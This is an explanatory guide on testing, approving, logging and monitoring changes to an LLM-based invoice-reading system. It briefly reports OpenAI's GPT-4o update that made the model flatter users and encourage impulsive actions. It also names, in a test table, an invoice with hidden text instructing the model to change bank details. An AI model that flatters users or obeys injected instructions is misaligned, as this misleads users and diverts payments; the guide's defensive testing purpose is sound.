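Prompt edits that look sensible can also make results worse. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested several prompts on two small open-weight models, with 30 cases per task. On a task that involved answering questions from supplied documents and citing them, adding general-purpose rules to the user prompt reduced one model's passes from 26 to 9. Firmer instructions about the output format, however, improved data extraction in both models. The tests are too small to predict the effect on a current model, but they show why a company should test a prompt edit separately on each task that uses the prompt.

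Because settings interact, the company should also give the whole set one version number. For example, "Configuration 14" could refer to a specific model version, prompt, index and cut-off that were tested together.

### One change from request to release

Suppose the invoice model often returns the printed total even when the company has paid a deposit, and the automatic checks don't catch the error. A team member proposes adding a sentence to the prompt: "If the invoice shows a deposit, subtract it from the total." In the request, they name the configuration's owner, give the reason for the change and list the kinds of invoice where it might cause errors.

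The author then runs the old and new prompts on the same 1,000 invoices with verified answers.

| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt right | 962 | 8 |
| Old prompt wrong | 14 | 16 |

The new prompt reduces errors from 30 to 24. It corrects 14 of the old prompt's errors but gets 8 invoices wrong that the old one read correctly. Researchers call these new errors negative flips, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites evidence that an updated model can produce them even when it is better on average. The overall gain is also weak evidence that the new prompt is better. If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 would occur about 29% of the time.

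Reading the eight invoices is more useful than comparing the totals. Suppose they all charge a refundable deposit on pallets, and the model now subtracts the deposit when it should include it. The author changes the wording to "a deposit already paid" and tests again on invoices that were not used to choose the new wording.

Someone other than the change's author approves it after reviewing the error counts and the invoices that only the new version gets wrong. In an example from COSO, a retrained expense-monitoring model returns to use only after people have tested it side by side with the previous version and both the control's owner and the reviewers have signed off.

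A staged release limits the damage from faults the tests missed. Sending 5% of invoices to the new prompt for a month would cover 500 invoices, and the company would expect about 15 errors at the old rate of 3%. That sample is large enough to reveal a serious fault but too small to detect a rise to 4%. The company learns more from a shadow run, in which the software applies both prompts to every invoice, pays according to the old one and sends the disagreements to a clerk. If the prompts disagree on 1.5% of invoices, the clerk has 150 to check in a month, for $300 plus the cost of running the model twice.

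Before release, the team also agrees on what would trigger a rollback and who can order it. That person shouldn't need new approval, because the old configuration was already approved. But restoring the old prompt doesn't correct payments already made. If the new prompt ran for 15 days, the company has about 5,000 invoices to recheck, starting with those that mention a deposit.

### Changes that passed their tests

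AI companies test their changes far more heavily than most customers could, but still release bad ones. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

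The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead. It didn't announce the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle. On the night of 27 April it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and the next day it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI now plans to let qualitative concerns like the testers' block a release even when the test results are good. An approver at the invoice company also needs to be able to block a change on those grounds.

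A very short edit can also get past weeks of testing. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes to its programming agent in March and April 2026:

| Change | Days in effect | Why Anthropic released it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 34 | Tests showed slightly worse results but much shorter waits |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour, which a bug repeated on every later turn | 15 | The code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test |
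| A system-prompt line limiting the length of answers | 4 | Several weeks of tests showed no decline |

After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for two models, so Anthropic withdrew the length limit. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever this system prompt changes. Changes that might reduce quality also get a waiting period and a gradual release.

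Both accounts come from the companies responsible, and neither gives an error rate for ordinary office tasks. They are still good evidence that a change can pass its tests and have a real fault, because the companies were admitting mistakes. The invoice team should therefore put as much effort into rolling back changes quickly as into approving them.

### Thresholds that loosen one step at a time

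COSO's "threshold creep" can happen even when every change has a good reason. Suppose a manager lowers the cut-off four times in a year because the review queue is too long. Each step releases another 250 invoices a month, and these four groups contain 8, 10, 12 and 15 errors respectively. No single step looks alarming, and after all four, the expected number of errors in the monthly sample of 400 accepted invoices has risen only from 6 to about 7.

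Together, however, the steps send 45 more errors a month past the clerks, who would have caught 70% of them. The company saves $2,000 a month on checks and loses $6,300 on wrong payments. To prevent this, the approver should compare each proposed cut-off with the one the company originally validated, not just with the current one. A temporary change, such as a cut-off that a manager lowers during a busy month, should also have an end date, as COSO suggests for rules that suppress alerts.

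The manager in this example is under pressure to shorten the queue and can see the saving but not the extra errors. This is a practical reason for COSO's rule that the people who configure the system shouldn't also review its outputs. Someone who isn't responsible for the queue should draw the monthly sample and report the error rate. In a very small team, a manager from another department could do this.

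Separate roles also protect against deliberate changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached people using the chatbot Grok on X. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Software that blocks a prompt's release until a second person approves it might stop a rogue employee, but a written approval rule wouldn't.

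### Changes the company doesn't make

A company that rents a model can refer to it by a general name or a fixed version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) gives the example of "gpt-4o", which can point to newer versions over time, and "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which names one version. If the company uses the general name, the model's behaviour can change without any edit to the company's software.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model providers disclose. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only five documented a way to stay on a chosen version. Two published a list of which version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months.

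Fixing the model version prevents a planned upgrade from reaching the payment run untested, but it doesn't prove which model produced an answer. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets an outsider verify that the model it is serving is the one it evaluated. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, comes closer by identifying each version with a code computed from its contents. The study relied on public information and one person's scoring, so it measures what customers can check, not how often providers secretly change models.

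Some evidence suggests that providers change model services without announcing it. Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 model services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to be stable because the files are public. None involved the 19 OpenAI services in the study. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, or show whether answers got worse. When the researchers asked two hosting companies for details, both declined, though one added that it makes changes regularly.

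Faults in the surrounding software can also degrade a model that nobody meant to change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults in August and September 2025. From 5 August, the first sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic later raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. The fault affected some customers much more than others because later requests in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server.

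The second fault occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a bug that could discard the most probable next token. Engineers exposed it when they removed an old workaround they thought was no longer needed. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A fixed version name would not have protected a customer from any of these faults.

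Providers also retire fixed versions. Anthropic stopped offering Claude 3 Haiku directly on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. A company therefore needs the retirement date from the service it uses, and enough time before then to compare the replacement with the old version. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the hosting company Groq automatically moves some requests for older models to newer ones. The customer's settings would then still show the old name. COSO suggests requiring vendors to give notice of changes, or verifying changes independently.

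Sometimes the company sets up a backup model to take over automatically when the first is unavailable. Suppose the backup gets 6% of invoices wrong, compared with 3% for the first model. If it handles 500 invoices during an outage, it makes about 30 errors instead of 15. The bigger danger is that the confidence cut-off for skipping review was validated for the first model's scores. If the backup gives almost every answer a score of 99%, nearly all 30 errors skip review. The company should test the backup as a separate configuration with its own cut-off. If it hasn't, the invoices should wait for the first model, since a delay of a few hours rarely matters for a payment due in 30 days.

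### Different answers to identical requests

The same request can produce different answers even when no setting has changed. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the answer should be the same every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

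The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to a very large number and then subtracting the large number can give 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of this batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices, doesn't solve this problem, because the seed controls only deliberate randomness.

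*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) found that running a small model's inputs in a batch of 32 instead of alone changed the top token in 62 of 32,640 predictions, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of predictions in which the two leading tokens were closest. A model might therefore read a smudged digit differently between runs, but should rarely do so with a clearly printed total. In another test, the small numerical differences disappeared for inputs of 512 tokens but affected more than half of predictions at some other lengths. A company that tests repeatability on documents of only one length could therefore miss the problem.

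Special software can remove this variation. It made all 1,000 answers about Feynman identical, but in a separate speed test a batch of work took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. The software makes answers repeatable but no more accurate, and it is mainly an option for companies that run their own models.

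Most companies need only allow for the variation when they test a change. The invoice team can run the old prompt twice on the same 1,000 invoices. If 6 answers differ between those runs and 8 differ when the team switches to a new prompt, the new prompt may have had no effect.

### What to record about each output

Suppose a supplier asks in June why it received $1,840 in January for a $1,480 invoice. Running the invoice again may not reproduce the error, because the answer can vary and the vendor may have retired the model. The investigator needs a record from January. COSO calls this an AI "bill of materials" and lists prompts, outputs, system messages, model version, parameters and plugins. For the invoice model, a useful log would contain:

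- the invoice image and any extracted text, exactly as the model received them
- the complete prompt, including the system prompt and any passages the software retrieved
- the configuration number, the model version requested and the version name the service returned
- the temperature and other settings, and any tools the model used
- the raw answer, and the answer after filters had changed it
- the confidence score, the cut-off at the time and the result of each automatic check
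- the name of anyone who reviewed the invoice, what they changed and when.

With this record, the investigator can tell whether the scanner blurred the digit, the model misread it or a clerk approved a doubtful value. The log should also be searchable by configuration number, so that if configuration 14 turns out to be faulty, the team can list every payment that depended on it.

The log should include the retrieved passages in full, because an index's name is little use once someone has rebuilt the index. People who can change the configuration shouldn't be able to edit the log. The log will contain suppliers' prices and bank details, so the company has to restrict access and set a date for deleting old entries. COSO describes the aim of documentation as "traceability, not paperwork", and wants the amount to match the importance of the task.

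### Prompts that change every day

Some teams edit their prompts every day, and a full comparison, two signatures and a month-long shadow run for each edit would bring that work to a halt. Staff might also evade the process by copying the prompt into a tool nobody controls. The company can avoid this by matching the checks to the harm a change could do:

| Possible harm | Example | Checks before release |
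|---|---|---|
| Low | The prompt for an internal spending summary | The author saves the new version and a reason |
| Medium | Rewording the prompt that reads invoices | An automatic test on 200 invoices, and a second person's approval the same day |
| High | A new model, a lower cut-off or wider permissions | A full comparison, two approvers and a shadow run |

The size of an edit is a poor guide to the right level. The length limit that Anthropic withdrew was two short sentences, but combined with other prompt changes it made Claude Code worse at programming. The medium level can be quick. Commey recommends test sets of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run after every change. Testing 200 invoices takes minutes and, at 2 cents each, costs $4.

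A quick test can still miss a small decline. If an edit breaks 1% of invoices, there is about a 13% chance that none of them is among the 200 tested. If it breaks 0.2%, or 20 invoices a month, the chance is 67%. Twenty such edits could together break up to 4% of invoices, more than the model's original error rate. The team should therefore compare the current prompt each week with the last fully tested version, using the larger test set. Alternatively, the team could let staff edit a test copy as often as they like and release the combined result once a week.

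Urgent fixes also need a faster route. Anyone on duty could immediately restore an approved version or stop automatic payments. If a new prompt has to go live at once, a second person could review it within a day, and clerks could check every invoice it processes until then. The extra work would discourage staff from calling every edit urgent.

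## Testing unusual cases before release

Running a new prompt on 1,000 verified invoices shows how it handles the documents the company receives most often. It shows much less about edge cases, which are inputs that are rare or unlike the typical ones and on which the error rate may be much higher. Edge cases still lie within the use-case boundary, so the system has to handle them properly. Two other kinds of difficult input need different tests.

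| Input | Example | What the test should confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Edge case | A supplier's invoice that arrived by fax | The model reads it correctly, or the software sends it to a clerk |
| Out-of-scope input | A delivery contract that somebody uploaded by mistake | The software rejects it |
| Deliberate attack | An invoice with hidden text telling the model to change bank details | The bank details stay the same, whatever the model answers |

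The company can count how many faxes arrive and estimate how many it will misread, but it can't do this for attacks. Attackers can choose their inputs in response to the defences, as Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*. A fraudster who finds one wording that works will use it again, so tests for attacks have to look for the worst result rather than the average one.

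### Finding edge cases

COSO recommends asking "What if…" questions about each use of AI and writing down the scenarios, so that auditors can use them too. The invoice team might ask what happens if a supplier sends a credit note with a negative total, if one file contains two invoices, or if a Canadian supplier writes "$" for Canadian dollars. The clerks who handle invoices will probably think of more such cases than the people who configured the model. Past exceptions, clerks' corrections and suppliers' complaints are also good sources of real cases.

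The team can also take an ordinary invoice and change one thing at a time, such as scanning it badly, translating it into French, stretching it to 40 pages or deleting the due date. If the model's answer becomes wrong after a single change, the team knows the cause. Even the prompt's format can matter. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open-weight model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. That result doesn't show how often users would encounter a bad format.

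Some edge cases look ordinary. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) changed the names and numbers in school maths problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In another problem, 81% of the errors by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite occurred when one area was 35. Nobody in a "what if" session would have suggested those numbers, so it is worth having software generate test invoices with many different amounts and dates.

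Near-misses test whether a model applies a rule or only recognises a familiar situation. Ahuja's finance tests included company names that differed only in their legal suffix, such as BV and NV. They also included a client that fell just below all three size thresholds in the EU's investment rules. The right answer was "retail", although the description resembled that of a large company. The invoice team could similarly test a $1,480 invoice that offers a discount on orders above $1,500.

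The test should also include questions whose right answer is "not stated". These work best in pairs, such as an invoice that gives payment terms and a copy with those terms removed. A model that invents terms fails on the copy, and a model that always answers "not stated" fails on the original.

Tests like these find faults, but they don't measure how often those faults will cause failures in use. Zhao illustrates the difference with a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once every 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. If the invoice model fails 40 of 100 specially written cases, the team has learned a lot about the model's weaknesses but can't conclude that it will misread 40% of invoices.

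### Building the reference test set

A reference test set is a fixed collection of inputs with verified answers, which the team runs again after every change. The invoice team could build one from three parts:

| Part | Number of invoices | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of last year's invoices | 1,000 | Estimate the overall error rate |
| Random sample of last year's faxes | 300 | Estimate the error rate on faxes |
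| Invoices written for the test, such as near-misses | 100 | Find faults |

For the real invoices, two clerks should separately enter the amount and terms from the original document, and a third person should settle any disagreement. At $5 an entry, the two entries cost $13,000 for 1,300 invoices. Having one clerk correct the model's answers would be cheaper, but the clerk would miss some errors. If the model misreads 30 of the 1,000 random invoices and the clerk catches 70% of those errors, the answer key will contain nine wrong answers. A later model that read every invoice correctly would then appear to have an error rate of 0.9%.

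Software can also produce documents with known answers. Ahuja's program chose the values first and then wrote a document around them, so nobody had to read the document to work out the right answers. Even so, the faulty answer key mentioned earlier marked correct answers as wrong. It classified a client as above the legal size thresholds when all the client's figures were below them, and a model that made the same mistake appeared to make no errors.

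Ahuja noticed the problem only because the result looked implausible. The study now recalculates the answers from the finished documents wherever this takes only arithmetic, but it has no such check for answers that require legal judgment. A company should therefore have someone reread the document whenever several good models "fail" the same case. It shouldn't simply adopt the models' answer, since different models often make the same error.

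### What a clean test result proves

Suppose the model passes every test. If its true error rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Lijo uses the same rule to calculate how many error-free checks would justify ending review.

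| Tests without an error | Exact upper limit | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

If 300 tests produce no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%, but that could still mean up to 100 wrong invoices out of 10,000 a month.

The result is much weaker for rare types of invoice. If scanned faxes are 2% of invoices, 300 random tests contain about 6 of them. If all six are read correctly, the 95% upper limit on the error rate for faxes is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%. The company receives 200 faxes a month, so it could be misreading nearly 80 of them even after a test with no errors. There is also about a 15% chance that the sample contains three or fewer faxes.

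Rare groups therefore need their own samples. If the team samples faxes separately, 59 correct readings in a row bring the upper limit on the fax error rate down to 5%, and 300 bring it down to 1%. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) describes this approach, stratified sampling, as a way to get more precise estimates when errors are rare.

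To calculate the overall error rate, the team has to weight each group by its share of real invoices. Suppose faxes make up 2% of real invoices, and the model gets 15% of faxes and 2.75% of other invoices wrong. The overall rate is 0.02 × 15% + 0.98 × 2.75%, or about 3%. Pooling the 1,000 random invoices with the 300 extra faxes would give about 5.8%, because faxes are far more common in the test than in real work.

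The team should choose its groups before it sees the results. Lijo calculates what happens if a company tests many tasks ten times each and calls a task reliable when at least nine answers are right. If the true success rate is 80% on every task, about 38% of the tasks will qualify by luck, and their measured success rate will average 93%. A company would make the same mistake if it stopped checking the suppliers on which its model did best. It can avoid this by testing the model again on new invoices from those suppliers.

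When a test does find errors, the decision to release should still depend on the upper limit, not the measured rate. In an invented example from Zhao, a company will accept a customer-support system only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations go seriously wrong. The measured rate is 1.8%, but the upper limit is 2.9%, so the system doesn't qualify. Its true rate may well be below 2.5%, and a larger test might show this.

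### The disappearing clause

Good results on one document type can hide poor results on another. In a case that COSO calls "The Disappearing Clause", a legal team's extractor worked well on clean PDFs but poorly on scanned faxes. The team was looking for termination for convenience clauses, which let a party end the contract without a breach by the other side. Missed clauses are hard to notice because a contract whose clause the extractor missed looks the same in the results as a contract that never had one.

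COSO gives no figures, but suppose 95% of the contracts are clean PDFs and the rest are faxes. If the extractor finds 98% of the clauses in the PDFs but only half of those in the faxes, its overall success rate is still 95.6%, which hides the poor results on faxes. COSO suggests tracking accuracy separately for each type of document, which would reveal the difference.

The team's fix was to identify faxes automatically, send those with low confidence scores to people, and have reviewers confirm the extracted clauses. This would still let some errors through. A fax can have a high confidence score even if the extractor missed its clause, and a reviewer who only confirms extracted clauses never sees the missing ones. Someone would also need to read a random sample of the faxes in which the extractor found nothing. If the team had made faxes a permanent part of its reference test set and rerun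 them every week, it would probably have noticed the vendor's faulty update well before its quarterly check.

### Why repeated runs are not separate cases

Suppose the invoice team has only six faxes and runs each one 50 times, getting 300 results without an error. If the model misreads faxes with a header printed across the total, and none of the six has one, more runs won't reveal the problem. The upper limit on the share of faxes that the model consistently misreads is still 39%, because the team has tested only six faxes.

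Different inputs can also be too similar to count as independent tests. In Lijo's experiment, a model drafted 140 financial briefs without an error, which gives an upper limit of 2.1% on the error rate if the briefs were independent. Lijo calls this limit generous because the briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings. If all the briefs from one set succeeded or failed together, there would be only 20 independent tests and the limit would be about 14%. Testing several invoices from the same supplier has the same problem.

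Repeated runs help find inputs on which a model fails only occasionally. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested two small open-weight models on 5,694 prompts from a safety test, first five times per prompt and then, separately, 150 times per prompt.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers in 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
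| Unsafe answers in 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no unsafe answer in 5 runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of those, prompts with an unsafe answer in the 150 runs | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

Five runs were enough to estimate the overall failure rate, but they missed many of the prompts that could fail. The researchers trained a program to predict which apparently safe prompts were most likely to fail later. The top-ranked 10% contained 25% of the later failures for Qwen and 19% for Gemma. Simply ranking prompts by their similarity to those that had already failed worked almost as well.

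The counts of hidden failures are probably somewhat inaccurate, because an automated judge labelled the answers and agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of 200. Over 150 runs, an occasional labelling mistake can make a safe prompt look like one that sometimes fails. The invoice team should still spend most of its testing budget on different invoices, then rerun the clean ones that most resemble those the model got wrong.

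### Estimating failures too rare to see

Direct testing becomes very expensive when failures are extremely rare. Kim and colleagues calculate that if a model fails once in 100,000 attempts, measuring the rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 10 million runs. Their alternative takes advantage of the way errors cluster on particular inputs:

1. Write a problem with variable parts, such as names and numbers, and a right answer that software can calculate.
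2. Run the model on random versions and collect the ones it gets wrong.
3. Choose the values that appear in those errors more often, and repeat the process for ten rounds.
4. Count the errors, but give less weight to those from inputs that the software chose more often than normal.

The last step corrects for deliberately favoring difficult inputs. For example, if the software picks one supplier's invoices 20 times as often as they occur, each error on them counts as one-twentieth of an error.

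In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing for an equally precise estimate. At the same settings, the median reduction across 17 combinations of model and problem was about 4.6-fold, and one combination showed no reduction. The researchers counted the majority vote of up to 24 answers as a single result, which makes errors more consistent and easier to target. In the best case, using a vote of 8 answers instead of 16 shrank the reduction from 156-fold to less than threefold. A company that uses a single answer for each invoice should expect a modest reduction.

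The estimates revealed differences that an ordinary test would miss. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time. Both were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed more than twice as often.

Other methods need access to the model's internals. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied faults that developers had tried to remove by fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). In their main example, 2,000 runs usually produced no failures, and they conclude that seeing none does not establish the failure rate. Their method reverses the effect of the fine-tuning until the fault becomes common, measures the failure rate there, and extrapolates back to the rate in the fine-tuned model. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs, 37 of 41 estimates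 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method requires the model's token probabilities from before and after fine-tuning.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) follow many partly written answers at once and concentrate on those that seem headed for failure, judging by the model's internal calculations. Most companies that rent a model can't see those calculations, so they would have to ask the vendor for estimates made this way.

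Testers can also forecast how many failures will appear as use grows. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, fitted a line to the ten riskiest questions and extended it to larger numbers of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 10% could mean a true risk anywhere from 1% to 100%, but a test that found no failures would have given no forecast. The method assumes that the test questions come from the same source as the real ones.

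At 10,000 invoices a month, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means about one wrong invoice every ten months. The invoice team has little reason to measure a rate that low. If a single error could be ruinous, a payment cap is a better use of its money. Measuring such low rates is more useful to model vendors, whose systems may answer millions of requests a day.

### Inputs nobody imagined

All of these estimates depend on which inputs the testers chose. Kim and colleagues' method can show that the fraction 2/7 causes errors, but only because the researchers made the fraction one of the parts that vary. Zhao likewise warns that reweighting the results can't make up for a kind of input that the test left out.

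A random sample of real invoices includes types that nobody thought to list, but it can still miss rare ones. A type that makes up 0.1% of invoices, or ten a month, has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, shows roughly how many future invoices will have a layout that the sample doesn't contain. If 12 of the 1,000 sampled invoices have a layout that appears only once in the sample, then about 12 in 1,000 future invoices, or 120 a month, will have a layout that isn't in the sample. This works only while suppliers keep sending the same mix of invoices, and it can't allow for a format that nobody uses yet.

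The company can prepare for unfamiliar layouts without predicting them. Software can compare each invoice with the layouts in the reference test set and hold any new one for a clerk, which would cost about $240 a month for 120 invoices at $2 each. COSO recommends that two people review each new template before the company uses it in production. Neither measure would catch new content in a familiar layout, such as prices that a regular supplier has started to state in thousands of dollars. If the model misses the note about this at the bottom of the page, the company will pay $18 instead of $18,000. The $20,000 cap won't stop a payment that is too small, but comparing the invoice with the purchase order would catch the error.

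## Detecting drift after release

A test before release measures the invoice system as it was that day. Drift is a change over time in a system's error rate or behaviour, whatever the cause. COSO uses "model drift" for a gradual loss of accuracy, but a system can also get worse while its model stays the same.

| What changed | Example | Signal that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The model or a setting | The vendor replaces the model | New answers on the reference test set |
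| The inputs | Faxes rise from 2% to 6% of invoices | Counts of each document type |
| The source documents | The list of agreed discounts is six months old | Document dates, and comparison with current contracts |
| The world | A supplier starts billing quarterly | Comparison of forecasts with outcomes |
| The reviewers | Clerks look less closely after months of correct readings | The share of planted errors they catch |

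The reference test set reveals only changes in the model or its settings, because its inputs are fixed. If the model misreads 15% of faxes and 2.75% of other invoices, the extra faxes in the table raise the overall error rate from 3% to about 3.5%, while the test results stay the same. Checking live invoices can also miss errors, since a clerk who looks up discounts in the same outdated list as the model will confirm the wrong discount.

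### When a shorter queue is bad news

A vendor's update might raise the model's confidence scores without making its readings more accurate. The review queue then shrinks from 2,000 invoices a month to 1,200, and the manager sees less work. If the 800 invoices that now skip review have the queue's usual error rate of 9%, they add 72 unreviewed errors a month, raising the total from 120 to 192. The queue also shrinks if the model starts inventing payment terms where it used to answer "not stated".

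COSO recommends watching for shifts in the distribution of confidence scores. This check needs no verified answers, so it can detect a shift quickly. On a day with 500 invoices, about 100 normally go to the queue, and chance alone rarely moves that number below 82 or above 118. A drop to 60 would stand out on the first day. The team should also count invoices by supplier, layout, language and file type.

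The team can't tell from such counts whether errors have increased, because cleaner scans would also shorten the queue. A sudden drop is a reason to check an extra sample of accepted invoices that week.

### Rerunning the reference test set

The routine is simple:

1. At release, run the test set twice and count how many answers differ by chance.
2. Run it again every week with the same configuration.
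3. Count the answers that have changed since release, as well as the total errors.
4. Read the changed answers to see what they have in common.

Running all 1,400 test invoices costs $28. As with prompt edits, overall accuracy can hide new errors, because corrections to other answers offset them. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. On questions from a US medical exam, accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of the answers changed.

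The study became famous for a much larger apparent drop in GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime, and many readers concluded that the model had become less capable. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that every number in the first version of the test was prime. In its test of 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite".

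Chen and colleagues later repeated the test with 500 primes and 500 composites, and accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Their composites included easy cases such as even numbers, while the critics had excluded numbers with small factors. This may explain why the March version did better than the critics would have expected.

The code test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. With the extra text removed, 70% of the June version's programs passed the tests, compared with 52% for the earlier version. The critique therefore distinguishes a model's capability from its behaviour, and finds no evidence that capability fell. But if a company's software can only process bare code, the change in behaviour is enough to stop it working. OpenAI offered both versions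 under dated names, so the study compared two known versions and didn't uncover a secret change.

### How many live outputs to check

A random sample of live outputs can reveal any kind of drift that makes the answers wrong, provided the checker works from current, independent evidence. The difficulty is that errors are rare. Let *p*₀ be the normal error rate and *p*₁ the higher rate the team wants to detect. With a one-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detection, the normal approximation gives a sample size of

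*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]².

The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the 80% chance of detection. For a rise in the error rate from 1.5% to 3%, *n* is about 525. In a sample of that size, the team would expect 8 errors at the normal rate and 16 at the higher rate, and would raise an alarm at about 13.

| Error rate rises from 1.5% to | Invoices to check | Cost at $5 each |
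|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4,039 | $20,195 |
| 2.5% | 1,098 | $5,490 |
| 3% | 525 | $2,625 |
| 5% | 120 | $600 |

The monthly sample of 400 accepted invoices has only about a 65% chance of revealing that the error rate has doubled. That figure assumes the team already knows the normal rate is 1.5%. If the team has to estimate the normal rate from an earlier sample, it needs about 1,210 invoices from before the change and another 1,210 from after it.

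A monitor that tracks only the total can also miss drift in a small group. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a mild decline in quality on a single topic. Separate monitors for each topic detected the decline, but a monitor that pooled all topics never did, even when a strong model graded 30% of the outputs.

### Why looking every day causes false alarms

A 5% test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time the team runs it on new data. Over 12 monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Over 20 daily tests, it is 64%. Retesting a growing sample raises the risk more slowly, but it keeps rising. When Li ran a common monitoring test after every new observation, it raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

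A sequential test allows the team to look after every invoice while keeping the total risk of a false alarm at 5%. One version works like a bet. The team starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the error rate has risen from 1.5% to 3%. Each error multiplies the balance by 0.03/0.015, which is 2. Each correct invoice multiplies it by 0.97/0.985, or about 0.985. If the true rate is still 1.5%, the average multiplier is

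0.015 × 2 + 0.985 × (0.97/0.985) = 1,

so the bet has no expected profit. Under a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that such a balance ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often anyone looks. The team raises an alarm at $20.

Statisticians call the balance an e-value. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) contrasts it with the usual p-value, which requires the tester to fix the sample size in advance. The bet takes about 550 invoices on average to detect a rate of 3%, slightly more than the fixed-sample test, but only about 120 to detect a rate of 6%.

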